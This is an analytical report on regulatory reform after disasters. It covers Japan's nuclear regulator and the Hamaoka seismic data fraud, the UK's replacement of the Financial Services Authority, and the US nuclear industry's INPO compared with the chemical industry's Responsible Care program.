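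A court has partly filled the gap in oversight of evacuation planning. In 2021 a district court barred the Tokai 2 reactor, northeast of Tokyo, from operating because local governments had not made adequate plans for the more than 900,000 people living within 30 kilometers. The Nuclear Regulation Authority had approved the reactor in 2018. In January 2024 the Noto earthquake blocked roads and destroyed houses near the idle Shika plant, which showed how easily an earthquake could make an evacuation plan useless.

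### False earthquake data at Hamaoka

Critics also say that the new regulator has not changed the culture of the power companies. The chairman of the parliamentary commission blamed the accident partly on Japanese habits such as "reflexive obedience". Gerald Curtis, an American scholar of Japanese politics, called this "the ultimate cop-out", because nobody has to take responsibility if culture is to blame. The authority can punish some of the behavior that a poor safety culture produces, but only after finding out about it. It prohibited TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant from 2021 to 2023 after security failures there.

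Chubu Electric's Hamaoka plant stands on the coast about 200 kilometers west of Tokyo, in an area where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. The company shut down its reactors in 2011 at the government's request, and in 2014 and 2015 it applied to restart two of them. To pass the Nuclear Regulation Authority's safety review, it had to estimate the strongest shaking the plant might experience, and a higher estimate could mean years of expensive reinforcement.

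Chubu told the authority that it had simulated 20 sets of seismic waves and used the one closest to the average. In fact, its employees first picked the wave they wanted and then chose 19 others that made it look average, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). A committee of outside lawyers examined 225 suspect assessments and found misconduct in at least 208. It could not judge the other 17 because records were missing.

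The authority had been reviewing Chubu's plant for more than a decade, with all its meetings open to the public, but it learned of the manipulation only from a whistleblower's tip. Senior managers had dismissed concerns that employees raised inside the company in 2019 and 2021. The authority investigated the tip for months and suspended its review in December 2025. Chubu disclosed the problem in January 2026.

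The manipulation had begun by about 2012, before the new standards took effect and before Chubu applied, so delays in the review cannot have started it. The lawyers did find that managers had harshly reprimanded the team responsible for the application because the review was taking so long, which critics of slow reviews could cite as a harmful side effect.

In September 2026 Chubu's president and chairman announced their resignations, and the company said it would withdraw both applications. Nippon.com then reported that Chubu would book a special loss of 380 billion yen, in *Chubu Electric to Book 380-B.-Yen Special Loss after Data Scandal* (2026). In November the company announced action against seven former executives and gave the industry minister a reform plan, according to *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026).

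The authority's staff have placed the case in the most serious of four categories, and Chubu can expect a penalty before the end of 2026, according to Japanese media reports summarized in *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别* (张, 2026). Under the old system, a company that ignored a revised earthquake guideline faced no penalty. But the commissioners still depend on companies for much of their data, and they would have learned of this fraud later, or never, if nobody at Chubu's plant or offices had been willing to report it. Chubu says it will apply again to restart the two reactors once it has reformed.

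## The abolition of the UK Financial Services Authority

Britain, like Japan, abolished a failed regulator by statute. The Financial Services Act 2012 closed the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which had supervised British banks through the financial crisis of 2007–2008, and new bodies took over its work in April 2013. Unlike Japan's power companies, British banks got most of their new duties from other laws, which makes it easier to examine how much of the later improvement came from the reorganization.

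### The tripartite system and Northern Rock

Gordon Brown, then the Labour chancellor, designed the pre-crisis system in 1997. He moved banking supervision from the Bank of England to the FSA, which came to regulate almost every financial company in the country. The FSA handled both prudential regulation, meant to keep banks solvent, and conduct regulation, meant to make them treat customers fairly. The Bank monitored the financial system as a whole but had few powers to act on the problems it found. The Treasury was responsible for legislation and for any use of public money.

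These "tripartite authorities" coordinated through a memorandum of understanding. In 2004 they identified gaps in their ability to deal with a failing bank but did not make closing them a priority, according to the National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock*. Britain still had no special legal procedure for taking over a failing bank when it needed one three years later.

Northern Rock was the country's fifth-largest mortgage lender. It had grown mainly through short-term borrowing from other financial institutions rather than from deposits, according to a US embassy cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*. When that lending dried up in August 2007, the bank had to ask the Bank of England for an emergency loan. Depositors queued to withdraw their savings until the government guaranteed them. The bank was nationalized in February 2008.

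The FSA's internal auditors found that supervisors had not pressed Northern Rock's managers on how the business would cope if markets changed. The FSA had assigned too few people to the bank, and FSA managers had not checked the quality of their work. Staff had not kept records of key meetings, according to *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms*. The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008) reported that about 18 months before the run, an FSA panel had decided that the bank needed only the lightest supervision and lengthened the gap between major risk reviews from two years to three.

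The FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, said that the supervision of Northern Rock was below an acceptable standard but that its effect on the outcome was "impossible to judge" (Langton, 2008, *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*). Better supervisors might have made the bank hold more cash, but few people expected the market it relied on to close altogether. The FSA's board treated the failure as one of execution. It promised more intensive supervision but reaffirmed its support for "more principles-based regulation", according to Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*.

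### Royal Bank of Scotland

Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) was a much larger failure. In October 2008 the government began a rescue that put £45.5 billion of capital into the bank. The FSA at first published only a brief statement on its investigation. After protests in Parliament it agreed to write a full account, and the House of Commons Treasury Committee appointed two outside reviewers to check it.

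The Financial Services Authority's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) attributes RBS's collapse to thin capital, reliance on short-term funding, doubtful loans, trading losses, the disastrous takeover of ABN AMRO and the wider panic. RBS and two partners bought ABN AMRO, a Dutch bank, in 2007. The information ABN AMRO supplied that April amounted to "two lever arch folders and a CD". RBS did not need the FSA's approval for the bid, so the FSA never formally considered whether the risks were acceptable.

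At RBS, unlike at Northern Rock, the supervisors had mostly done what the FSA wanted. The FSA's senior managers had deliberately given low priority to liquidity, a bank's ability to meet its immediate payments, and had assigned few staff to large banks. In June 2005 the FSA's chairman had assured Prime Minister Tony Blair that the agency used only a fraction of the resources American regulators devoted to similar banks.

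Adair Turner, who became chairman in September 2008, gives three reasons for these priorities in his foreword. Regulators around the world believed that markets were stable and that the existing capital rules were enough. Politicians wanted "light touch" regulation. And because the FSA was responsible for both soundness and conduct, it could focus less on soundness when banks seemed healthy. Funds Europe quotes the agency as admitting that it had been "too focused on conduct regulation".

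Only the last of these reasons concerns the FSA's structure. A separate prudential regulator applying the same capital rules under the same political pressure would probably have let RBS buy ABN AMRO too. Turner had an interest in spreading the blame beyond the FSA, but he had not run it before the crisis and was just as blunt about its mistakes.

### Twin peaks

In June 2010, a month after taking office, the Conservative chancellor George Osborne announced that he would abolish the FSA. He said that when the crisis came, nobody had known who was in charge. His Labour opponents had built the regulatory system, so abolishing it let him blame them for the crisis while fixing a real problem.

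The 2012 act divided the FSA's responsibilities as follows:

| Body | Main task |
|---|---|
| Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England | Keeping banks, insurers and large investment firms sound |
| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | How all financial firms treat customers and behave in markets, and the soundness of smaller firms |
| Financial Policy Committee, in the Bank of England | Risks to the financial system as a whole |

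People call this arrangement "twin peaks" because it has two main regulators of equal standing, each with its own goal. Michael Taylor, a former Bank of England official, popularized the phrase in a 1995 paper. He argued that the two goals require different skills and can conflict. For example, a large fine for mistreating customers reduces the capital that keeps a bank solvent. An agency with both goals must settle such conflicts internally, where Parliament can't easily see how.

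The third body, the Financial Policy Committee, deals with risks that banks share. Each bank may look sound on its own while, for example, all of them are lending against the same overpriced houses. The committee can make banks hold extra capital during a boom and let them use it in a slump. It cut this requirement from 1 per cent to zero in March 2020, as the pandemic reached Britain.

Other countries' experience gives only weak support for twin peaks. Australia separated the two tasks in 1998, and none of its large banks failed in the crisis, though a mining boom and a government guarantee of deposits also helped. The Netherlands adopted a similar split in 2002, but its government still had to nationalize one large banking group and rescue another in 2008.

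The FSA could separate its prudential and conduct supervisors without a new statute, and in April 2012, a year before it closed, it reorganized its staff into a unit for each. But Parliament had to legislate to give the Bank of England legal responsibility for supervising banks and to give the new Financial Policy Committee its powers.

### New duties for banks

Turner thought the most important change was Basel III, an international agreement that European Union law made binding on British banks from 2014. It sets minimum levels of capital, the money from shareholders that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Regulators measure capital as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, which count a risky loan more heavily than a safe one. A bank with risk-weighted assets of £100 billion and capital of 2 per cent becomes insolvent if it loses more than £2 billion.

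The Financial Services Authority estimated that RBS had a capital ratio of about 2 per cent at the end of 2007 under the Basel III definition. The new standard for a bank of its kind is 9.5 per cent in normal conditions, and a bank that falls short faces limits on dividends. Under those rules, RBS could not have paid any dividend from 2005 onward or launched the bid for ABN AMRO.

Another set of duties came from the Independent Commission on Banking, which the coalition government appointed in 2010 under the economist John Vickers. In 2011 it recommended "ring-fencing", or putting a large bank's ordinary deposits and loans into a company legally and financially separate from its investment bank. If the investment bank fails, customers should still be able to use their accounts. Parliament enacted this in the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013, and banks had to comply by January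 2019. HM Treasury's *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (2026) lists five groups with ring-fenced banks: Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander.

The same act made senior managers more accountable. The FSA's lawyers had found many bad decisions at RBS but no case against its top managers that they expected to win. A bank's collapse does not in itself make anyone liable, and there was no legal standard for how carefully a board must examine a takeover target. Turner suggested either making executives strictly liable or imposing automatic penalties, such as banning the directors of a failed bank from the industry unless they could show they had tried to prevent the failure.

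In 2012, after traders were caught rigging interest rates, both houses of Parliament set up a joint Commission on Banking Standards. It proposed that each senior banker should have defined responsibilities, and that a banker whose area broke the rules should have to prove that he or she had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament enacted both proposals, but the government dropped the reversed burden of proof before the regime started in March 2016, so regulators now have to prove that the banker did not take reasonable steps.

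Both of these commissions led to legislation within about two and a half years of reporting, a far better record than British inquiries generally have. They reported while the government still owned much of the banking system.

### Did the new structure or the new rules make banks safer?

The FSA could have enforced all three sets of rules. It had begun to reform its approach before the decision to abolish it, starting with liquidity in 2007 and capital in early 2008. Turner wrote that its fines had more than trebled in three years. The Banking Act 2009, which created a legal procedure for dealing with failing banks, also passed while the FSA was still in charge.

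RBS, which renamed itself NatWest Group in 2020, shows when capital improved:

| End of year | Common equity as a share of risk-weighted assets | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | About 2% | FSA |
| 2012 | 7.7% | FSA |
| 2024 | 13.6% | PRA |

*All on the Basel III definition. The first figure is the FSA's estimate and the second is RBS's own.*

About half of the increase came before the FSA closed. Much of that was taxpayers' money, and the bank also shrank, so the FSA should not get all the credit. But banks did begin rebuilding their capital under the old structure, partly in anticipation of Basel III. For the major British banks together, the ratio rose from between 4 and 5 per cent before the crisis to about 14.5 per cent at the end of 2017.

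The United States is a rough comparison, because it adopted Basel III but kept most of its many regulators. Among the large American banks in the Federal Reserve's stress tests, the ratio of common equity rose from 5.5 per cent in early 2009 to more than 12 per cent within about seven years. This ratio more than doubled without a move to twin peaks, so the British reorganization was probably not the main reason capital rose in Britain.

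Ring-fencing cannot explain any of the early improvement, since it took full effect only in 2019. An independent panel chaired by Keith Skeoch concluded in 2022 that ring-fencing had made large retail banks more resilient and easier to supervise, although no ring-fenced bank has had to survive the collapse of its investment bank. It would have done little for Northern Rock, which had hardly any investment banking, but more for RBS, where trading losses were part of the problem.

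The effect of personal accountability is the hardest to measure. In the best-known case, regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. They have punished few others. Supporters would reply that fines are rare because the regime works mainly by making managers careful, but fines would also be rare if regulators seldom investigated.

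The structure may still matter in a way that capital ratios do not show. Turner argued that a separate prudential regulator would keep its attention on soundness "even when most of the world assumes" that the risks are low. That would make little difference just after a crisis, when every regulator is strict, but more 15 or 20 years later.

### London Capital & Finance

The strongest evidence against the redesign comes from conduct regulation. London Capital & Finance sold high-interest "mini-bonds", mostly to ordinary savers, and advertised that the FCA had authorized it, although the authorization did not cover the bonds. The company collapsed in January 2019, after about 11,600 people had invested £237 million.

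The Treasury directed the FCA to commission an independent investigation by Elizabeth Gloster, a former appeal court judge. In December 2020 she concluded that the FCA had failed to regulate the company effectively. People had warned it about the company for years, but staff tended to treat the bonds as outside their responsibility and did not look at the business as a whole. Many had not been trained to spot signs of fraud in a company's accounts.

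The FCA apologized and accepted all nine recommendations Gloster addressed to it. It promised better training and use of data, and began removing authorizations that companies were not using. Andrew Bailey, who had run the FCA for most of the period and had since become governor of the Bank of England, also apologized, but said he had inherited serious problems and needed time to fix them. The government later compensated many of the bondholders for 80 per cent of their investment, up to £68,000 each.

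Gloster's findings show that a regulator can specialize in conduct and still regulate it badly, but not that the FSA would have done better. Much of the mis-selling of payment protection insurance, for which banks paid more than £38 billion in compensation, happened under the FSA in the years when it was supposedly too focused on conduct. Splitting up the FSA probably did not cause the FCA's failure, since the FCA was responsible for both the conduct and the soundness of a company this small.

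Criticism continued after the reforms. In November 2024 an informal cross-party group of members of Parliament and peers called the FCA "incompetent at best, dishonest at worst". The group's evidence came largely from victims of fraud, whistleblowers and former employees. The FCA said that it sympathized with people who had lost money but strongly rejected the description.

The reorganization had other drawbacks. Large banks now answer to two regulators, both of which request information and charge fees. The changeover took almost three years, and officials had to plan it during the euro crisis, while they were also worried about the banks. Ministers argued that even a slightly lower chance of another financial crisis would be worth far more than the reorganization cost. This holds if the new structure lowered the chance at all, but the same argument would justify almost any reorganization.

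### Loosening the rules by 2026

The 2012 act dropped an earlier requirement for the regulator to consider Britain's competitive position. Parliament restored the idea in a stronger form in 2023, when it gave the PRA and the FCA a secondary objective of supporting economic growth and international competitiveness. Some politicians think this objective has changed too little. In the June 2026 debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026), the Conservative peer Baroness Neville-Rolfe cited a Lords committee's view that regulation had "swung too far towards elimination of all risk".

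The Labour government's Financial Services and Markets Bill would change the structure and the rules. It would abolish the Payment Systems Regulator, which Parliament created in the 2013 act, and give its work to the FCA. Some of the regulator's staff have already moved to the FCA, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *PSR annual report and accounts 2025/26* (2026), but the regulator keeps its legal powers until Parliament passes the bill. UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026) shows the bill was in committee in the House of Commons on November 27.

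Ministers intend to keep ring-fencing but make it more flexible. They had already raised the threshold from £25 billion to £35 billion of core deposits in 2025. The bill would let the Treasury move detailed restrictions from legislation into the PRA's rulebook, and let the PRA drop rules that duplicate other protections. HM Treasury also proposes letting ring-fenced banks do some business that is now forbidden, up to 10 per cent of their risk-weighted assets for credit risk. It says this could release up to £80 billion of financing. Deposits cost banks less than market funding, so some growing companies could borrow more cheaply. But the ring-fence was meant to keep those deposits away from riskier business.

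The government's best argument is that regulators can now deal with a failing bank in ways that did not exist when Vickers reported, so some of his protections may be redundant. Moving details into a rulebook also lets the PRA correct mistakes without waiting for Parliament, though the PRA could loosen the restrictions just as quickly. Professional Adviser's *Lords warns financial services bill could weaken regulators' accountability* (2026) reported a Lords committee's warning that the bill could make the regulators' accountability to Parliament "redundant".

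The government wants to halve the burden of the senior managers' regime, according to RegTech Analyst's *New bill to reshape UK banking rules and consumer rights*. The bill would remove from legislation the part of the regime that covers staff below senior management and let regulators write their own rules for them. In October 2026 the regulators proposed a large cut in the number of roles that require enhanced checks. Companies could fill some senior posts by notifying the FCA instead of waiting for its approval. Lawyers said in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* that this might let unsuitable people in. The minister, Lord Stockwood, told the Lords that individuals would remain accountable for their decisions.

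Capital requirements are also coming down. On November 26, 2026 the Financial Policy Committee proposed changes that would cut major banks' requirements by about half a percentage point, according to Morningstar's *Bank of England Proposes Cut to U.K. Bank Capital Requirements* (2026). Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026) reported that the committee kept its benchmark for the whole system at 13 per cent, having lowered it from 14 per cent a year earlier. These figures include some capital besides common equity, so they are not directly comparable with those for RBS. The reductions are still small compared with the increase since 2007, and the committee warned that going further would leave banks less able to absorb a shock.

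## Two older industry bodies: nuclear operators and chemical makers

After their disasters, Japan and Britain passed laws that gave new regulators power over companies, but two American industries set up programs to police themselves. Both programs are old enough that researchers have been able to study their results. Nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Chemical makers adopted Responsible Care at the end of the 1980s, after the gas leak at Bhopal. Most people who have studied INPO think it made reactors safer. Responsible Care probably reduced serious accidents among its members, but there is no good evidence that it reduced their pollution.

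### Three Mile Island and the Kemeny Commission

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread what was happening and cut back the cooling water, and about half the reactor's core melted. Very little radiation escaped. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission of inquiry under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College.

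The utilities' chief executives had already incorporated INPO when the Kemeny Commission published its final report, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. The commissioners welcomed the idea. Their *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* states that "merely meeting the requirements of a government regulation does not guarantee safety", and that the industry should therefore also "set and police its own standards of excellence", perhaps through the new institute.

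The Kemeny Commission did not mean this as a substitute for regulation. Its *Commission Recommendations* also called on the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to enforce higher standards for how companies manage their plants. The NRC said it could carry out most of the recommendations without new powers from Congress.

### How INPO checks a plant

INPO collects data from every plant on equipment failures, power output and unexpected events, and lets each company compare its reactors with the rest of the industry's. It also inspects plants with teams that include staff from other utilities. If a team finds a large enough gap between a plant's practice and INPO's standards, it writes up an "area for improvement", as an INPO executive explains in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

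The teams can criticize things that are hard to prohibit by regulation. At one plant, evaluators wrote that managers did not spend enough time watching and coaching their staff. An NRC inspector would find it harder to cite a manager for expecting too little than to cite a company for skipping a required test. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, 2026).

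At the end of a visit, the team presents its findings to the utility's chief executive in person. INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the ratings confidential, but its president reads them out at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives. An executive with a badly run plant has to sit among people whose own companies would suffer if that plant had an accident. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling wanted oil executives to put similar pressure on one another. The oil industry later modeled its Center for Offshore Safety partly on INPO.

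A bad rating can also cost money. By 1984 Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insures American reactors, was asking at least one utility to let it see INPO's evaluations as a condition of coverage. Insurers still use INPO's standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

INPO cannot order a reactor to close, but in its first 15 years it persuaded some companies to shut down plants or delay opening them until they had fixed particular problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. The NRC can order a shutdown, and the political scientist Joseph Rees called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO has rarely gone to the NRC about a member. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), count only two occasions.

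Rees argues in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that utilities accepted all this because, after Three Mile Island, each company understood that an accident at any plant could ruin the whole industry. The 2011 accident at Fukushima later hurt the industry well beyond Japan, helping to end hopes of a nuclear revival in the United States and leading Germany to close its reactors. Utilities also lost little by sharing what they knew, because there were few of them and regulation limited competition between them.

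### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric operated two reactors at Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania. In 1988, the company's president sent the NRC a confidential letter that Zack Pate, the president of INPO, had written to the company's board (Austin, 1988). In it, Pate listed three years of warnings.

In December 1984 INPO's evaluators found that the plant's performance was declining. They told the chief executive that managers were unwilling to confront or correct poor work. INPO scheduled the next evaluation early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". NRC inspectors also complained about the managers' defensiveness, and the NRC's chairman privately raised his concerns with the chief executive. After an evaluation in October 1986, INPO improved the rating to 4.

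Late that year, the company hired six engineers from General Electric to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. The engineers reported the operators' behavior to managers and, when that did not work, to the NRC. On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered both reactors to shut down. Staff later told the company's investigators about video games and paper-ball fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

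The company's executives blamed the operators and announced a reorganization. INPO evaluated the plant again in September and rated it 5 again. When the evaluators presented their findings, the chief executive asked why they were telling him about these problems when the company had just reorganized. Pate wrote in his letter that "a reorganization solves few problems", especially if the same people move into new positions.

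Pate sent the letter to the board in January 1988. He called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and held senior management responsible. He also asked the company to send copies to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. The company's president, John Austin, resigned on February 3, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. In March the company named his successor and said its chief executive would retire, according to the NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988). In April it gave the NRC a comprehensive recovery plan, which NRC staff said had taken "considerable prodding by the NRC and other outside organizations". In August the NRC fined the company and its co-owners $1.25 million, the largest fine it had ever imposed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

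INPO identified the problem with management at Peach Bottom more than two years before the NRC shut the plant down, but neither private meetings nor the lowest possible rating fixed it. INPO had even improved the rating five months before the shutdown. Admirers of INPO cite the case as proof of its power because two top executives left within months of Pate's letter to the board. Pate wrote that letter nine months after the shutdown, when the company had two idle reactors and needed the NRC's permission to restart them, so the board had a strong reason to listen. King and Lenox write that the NRC ordered a shutdown after INPO revealed one of its assessments. If they mean Peach Bottom, they have the sequence wrong, since Pate's letter came after the shutdown.

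### Did INPO make reactors safer?

No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island in 1979. This is better evidence of safety than a decade without a major accident in offshore drilling, because the country's many reactors have together run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since then. If the risk of a meltdown had been one per 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of having none in that time would have been only about 1 per cent. The true risk was probably lower, but this doesn't tell us how much of the credit belongs to INPO.

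Unplanned shutdowns are far more common than meltdowns, so they are easier to study. Each one is a sign that something has gone wrong, and it puts demands on the safety systems. Camacho reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modeled INPO's effect in 1998 and concluded that it had reduced unplanned shutdowns and increased the time reactors ran at full power. American reactors produced about 56 per cent of their maximum output in 1980 and about 88 per cent in 2000.

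These gains were also profitable. Recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, according to an INPO executive, so companies had a commercial reason to follow much of INPO's advice. But a plant can also increase its output by putting off an inspection, so high output alone does not show that a reactor is safe.

INPO's effect is hard to judge, mainly because the NRC changed at the same time. Ten years after the accident, the NRC described "substantial changes" in its own practices and the industry's. Every utility with a reactor joined INPO and also had to follow the new federal rules, so researchers have no comparison group. Rees's favorable verdict is based on his close study of how INPO worked, not on an estimate of what would have happened without it.

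INPO and the NRC both failed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In the fall of 2001, NRC inspectors were worried enough about corrosion there to draft an emergency shutdown order. SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules* reports the NRC inspector general's finding that senior officials held off, partly to avoid hurting the plant's finances. In February 2002, workers found that corrosive fluid had eaten a football-sized hole in the steel vessel around the reactor core. INPO had not caught the problem either. In November 2004, it published *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*, a guide for its members.

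INPO's secrecy makes it harder to find out how often it misses such problems. Outsiders can't check whether plants with poor ratings have more trouble later, or whether INPO, whose board consists entirely of utility executives, goes easy on some members. People living near Peach Bottom had no way of knowing that it had received the lowest rating more than a year before it closed. INPO's defenders can reply that staff are more open about their mistakes when their answers won't end up in court or in a newspaper. That is plausible, but the secrecy also means that the public has to take the ratings on trust.

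### Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The accident damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of it fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted Responsible Care, a program Canadian producers had developed, and required all its members to participate.

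Responsible Care's six codes contained more than 100 management practices on subjects such as pollution, plant safety and transport. They did not specify the results a company had to achieve. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but let each company choose its own target. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

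Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled any by the time King and Lenox published their study.

### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They took the releases of toxic chemicals that plants must report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry. In 1990, 130 of the companies belonged to Responsible Care. These tended to be larger, better known and dirtier for their size and type of business than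 the others.

Members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. The difference was small, about a ninth of a standard deviation in companies' yearly improvement, but statistically significant. It was not significant when King and Lenox used a model based on how a company's performance changes when it joins or leaves. Few companies joined or left, so that model could easily have missed a real effect.

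They also found that after the program started, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, but members' by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that activists and others may have shifted their attention to companies outside the program. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so members did become cleaner. Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

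These results are hard to interpret because companies choose whether to join. The program would look worse than it was if companies joined because they found it difficult to cut pollution, and better than it was if they joined because they were about to clean up anyway.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to solve this problem with instrumental variables, which are factors that make a company more likely to join but should not otherwise affect pollution at the plant under study. Suppose local officials in New Jersey press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there. Meeting Responsible Care's standards then costs Dow less, so it may be more likely to join. If it does, its Louisiana plant joins too, although that plant has faced no new local pressure. Changes in the Louisiana plant's emissions should then reflect the program itself.

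An early version of the study, covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, found that membership did not reduce pollution relative to a plant's size. In some versions of the model, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution was 7 to 9 per cent higher than it would have been outside the program. The final version, published in 2013 and based on 3,278 plants, estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. Since the average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4 per cent a year, this would cancel roughly four years of progress.

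The estimate would be wrong if a company's plants affected each other directly. If Dow used what it learned at a New Jersey plant to clean up one in Louisiana, Responsible Care would look better than it was, so this can't explain the estimated increase in pollution. But if Dow moved its dirtiest production from New Jersey to Louisiana, the estimate would wrongly count the added pollution in Louisiana as an effect of the program. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but two research teams using different methods both failed to find a reduction, which is more telling.

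### Accidents

The same two economists reached a much more favorable conclusion about accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They studied 2,963 plants belonging to 1,867 companies over the same years. Their instrument was regulatory pressure over pollution, which makes companies more likely to join but should not directly affect accidents. They estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69 per cent. In their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they describe reportable accidents as those that kill at least one person or send three to the hospital.

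A reduction of 69 per cent seems too large for a program that relied on self-assessment. Pressure over pollution might lead a company to modernize its equipment, which could prevent accidents whether or not it joined Responsible Care. When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched members with similar non-members, they estimated a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. But matching can't account for differences missing from the data, such as how much managers care about safety. Even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

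The program could plausibly have reduced accidents without reducing pollution. An explosion is hard to hide, destroys the company's own equipment and injures its workers, so managers have good reason to use advice on preventing one. INPO's advice on avoiding shutdowns likewise often served its members' financial interests. Cutting emissions that are already legal, however, often costs money and mostly benefits people outside the company.

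Responsible Care may also have weakened the incentive that Rees thought was so important in the nuclear industry. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to the others after Bhopal, but that this harm decreased once the program existed. A company that suffers less from its rivals' accidents has less reason to press them to operate safely.

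### Outside certification

In 2002 the trade association, by then the American Chemistry Council, decided to require outside auditors to certify every member. Debra Phillips, who ran Responsible Care, explained in 2006 that performance had leveled off in some areas and that outsiders were calling for independent oversight. She added that regulation had caught up with the program, 87 per cent of which went beyond legal requirements in 1988 but only 25 per cent by 2002. Some members had objected that certification would turn the program into paperwork.

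Andrew King thought the changes were working. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he praised the industry for introducing certification and a system for disciplining members, and cited evidence that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste.

Later studies did not find the benefits he had hoped for. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with non-members' plants, 821 in all, from 1996 to 2010, before and after certification became mandatory in 2005. It found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used a similar method on 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on the frequency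 or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement.

One likely reason is that the auditors certified management systems. They checked whether a company had procedures for setting targets, training staff and investigating incidents, but the company could still set unambitious targets. INPO's teams, by contrast, watch people run the plant and compare them with the best operators in the industry.

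### What INPO had that Responsible Care lacked

| | INPO | Responsible Care |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs | Members of the trade association only; most chemical companies stayed out |
| Inspection | Teams that include staff from other utilities | Self-assessment, with optional peer review in the 1990s; outside auditors mandatory from 2005 |
| Sanctions | Embarrassment before other chief executives, pressure from insurers, appeals to the board | Expulsion, which the association had not used by 2000 |
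| Regulator in reserve | The NRC can close a badly managed plant | Federal agencies enforce their own rules, but not the codes |

Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most, but the weak results of certification suggest that adding inspectors is not enough if companies that do badly face few consequences. King puts direct sanctions first among the conditions for successful self-regulation, but antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another. INPO got around this limit partly because insurers and the NRC could penalize companies in ways it could not.

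Chemical companies also faced federal regulators, but the EPA and the workplace safety agency, OSHA, had far more companies to watch. These agencies could fine a plant for breaking a specific rule, but they had no general power to close it because its managers were complacent. An executive who ignored the Responsible Care codes therefore had much less to fear than one who ignored INPO.

INPO may now be losing some of these advantages. Dozens of new companies want to build reactors, though many have never run one. Camacho found in April 2026 that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot program for advanced reactors had joined INPO's program for suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join, and several others said they might. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was "too early for us to fully commit", partly because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Many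 of these companies are years away from generating electricity, so they may still join, especially if insurers insist. But an accident at a small startup could damage the older utilities as badly as one at a large plant.

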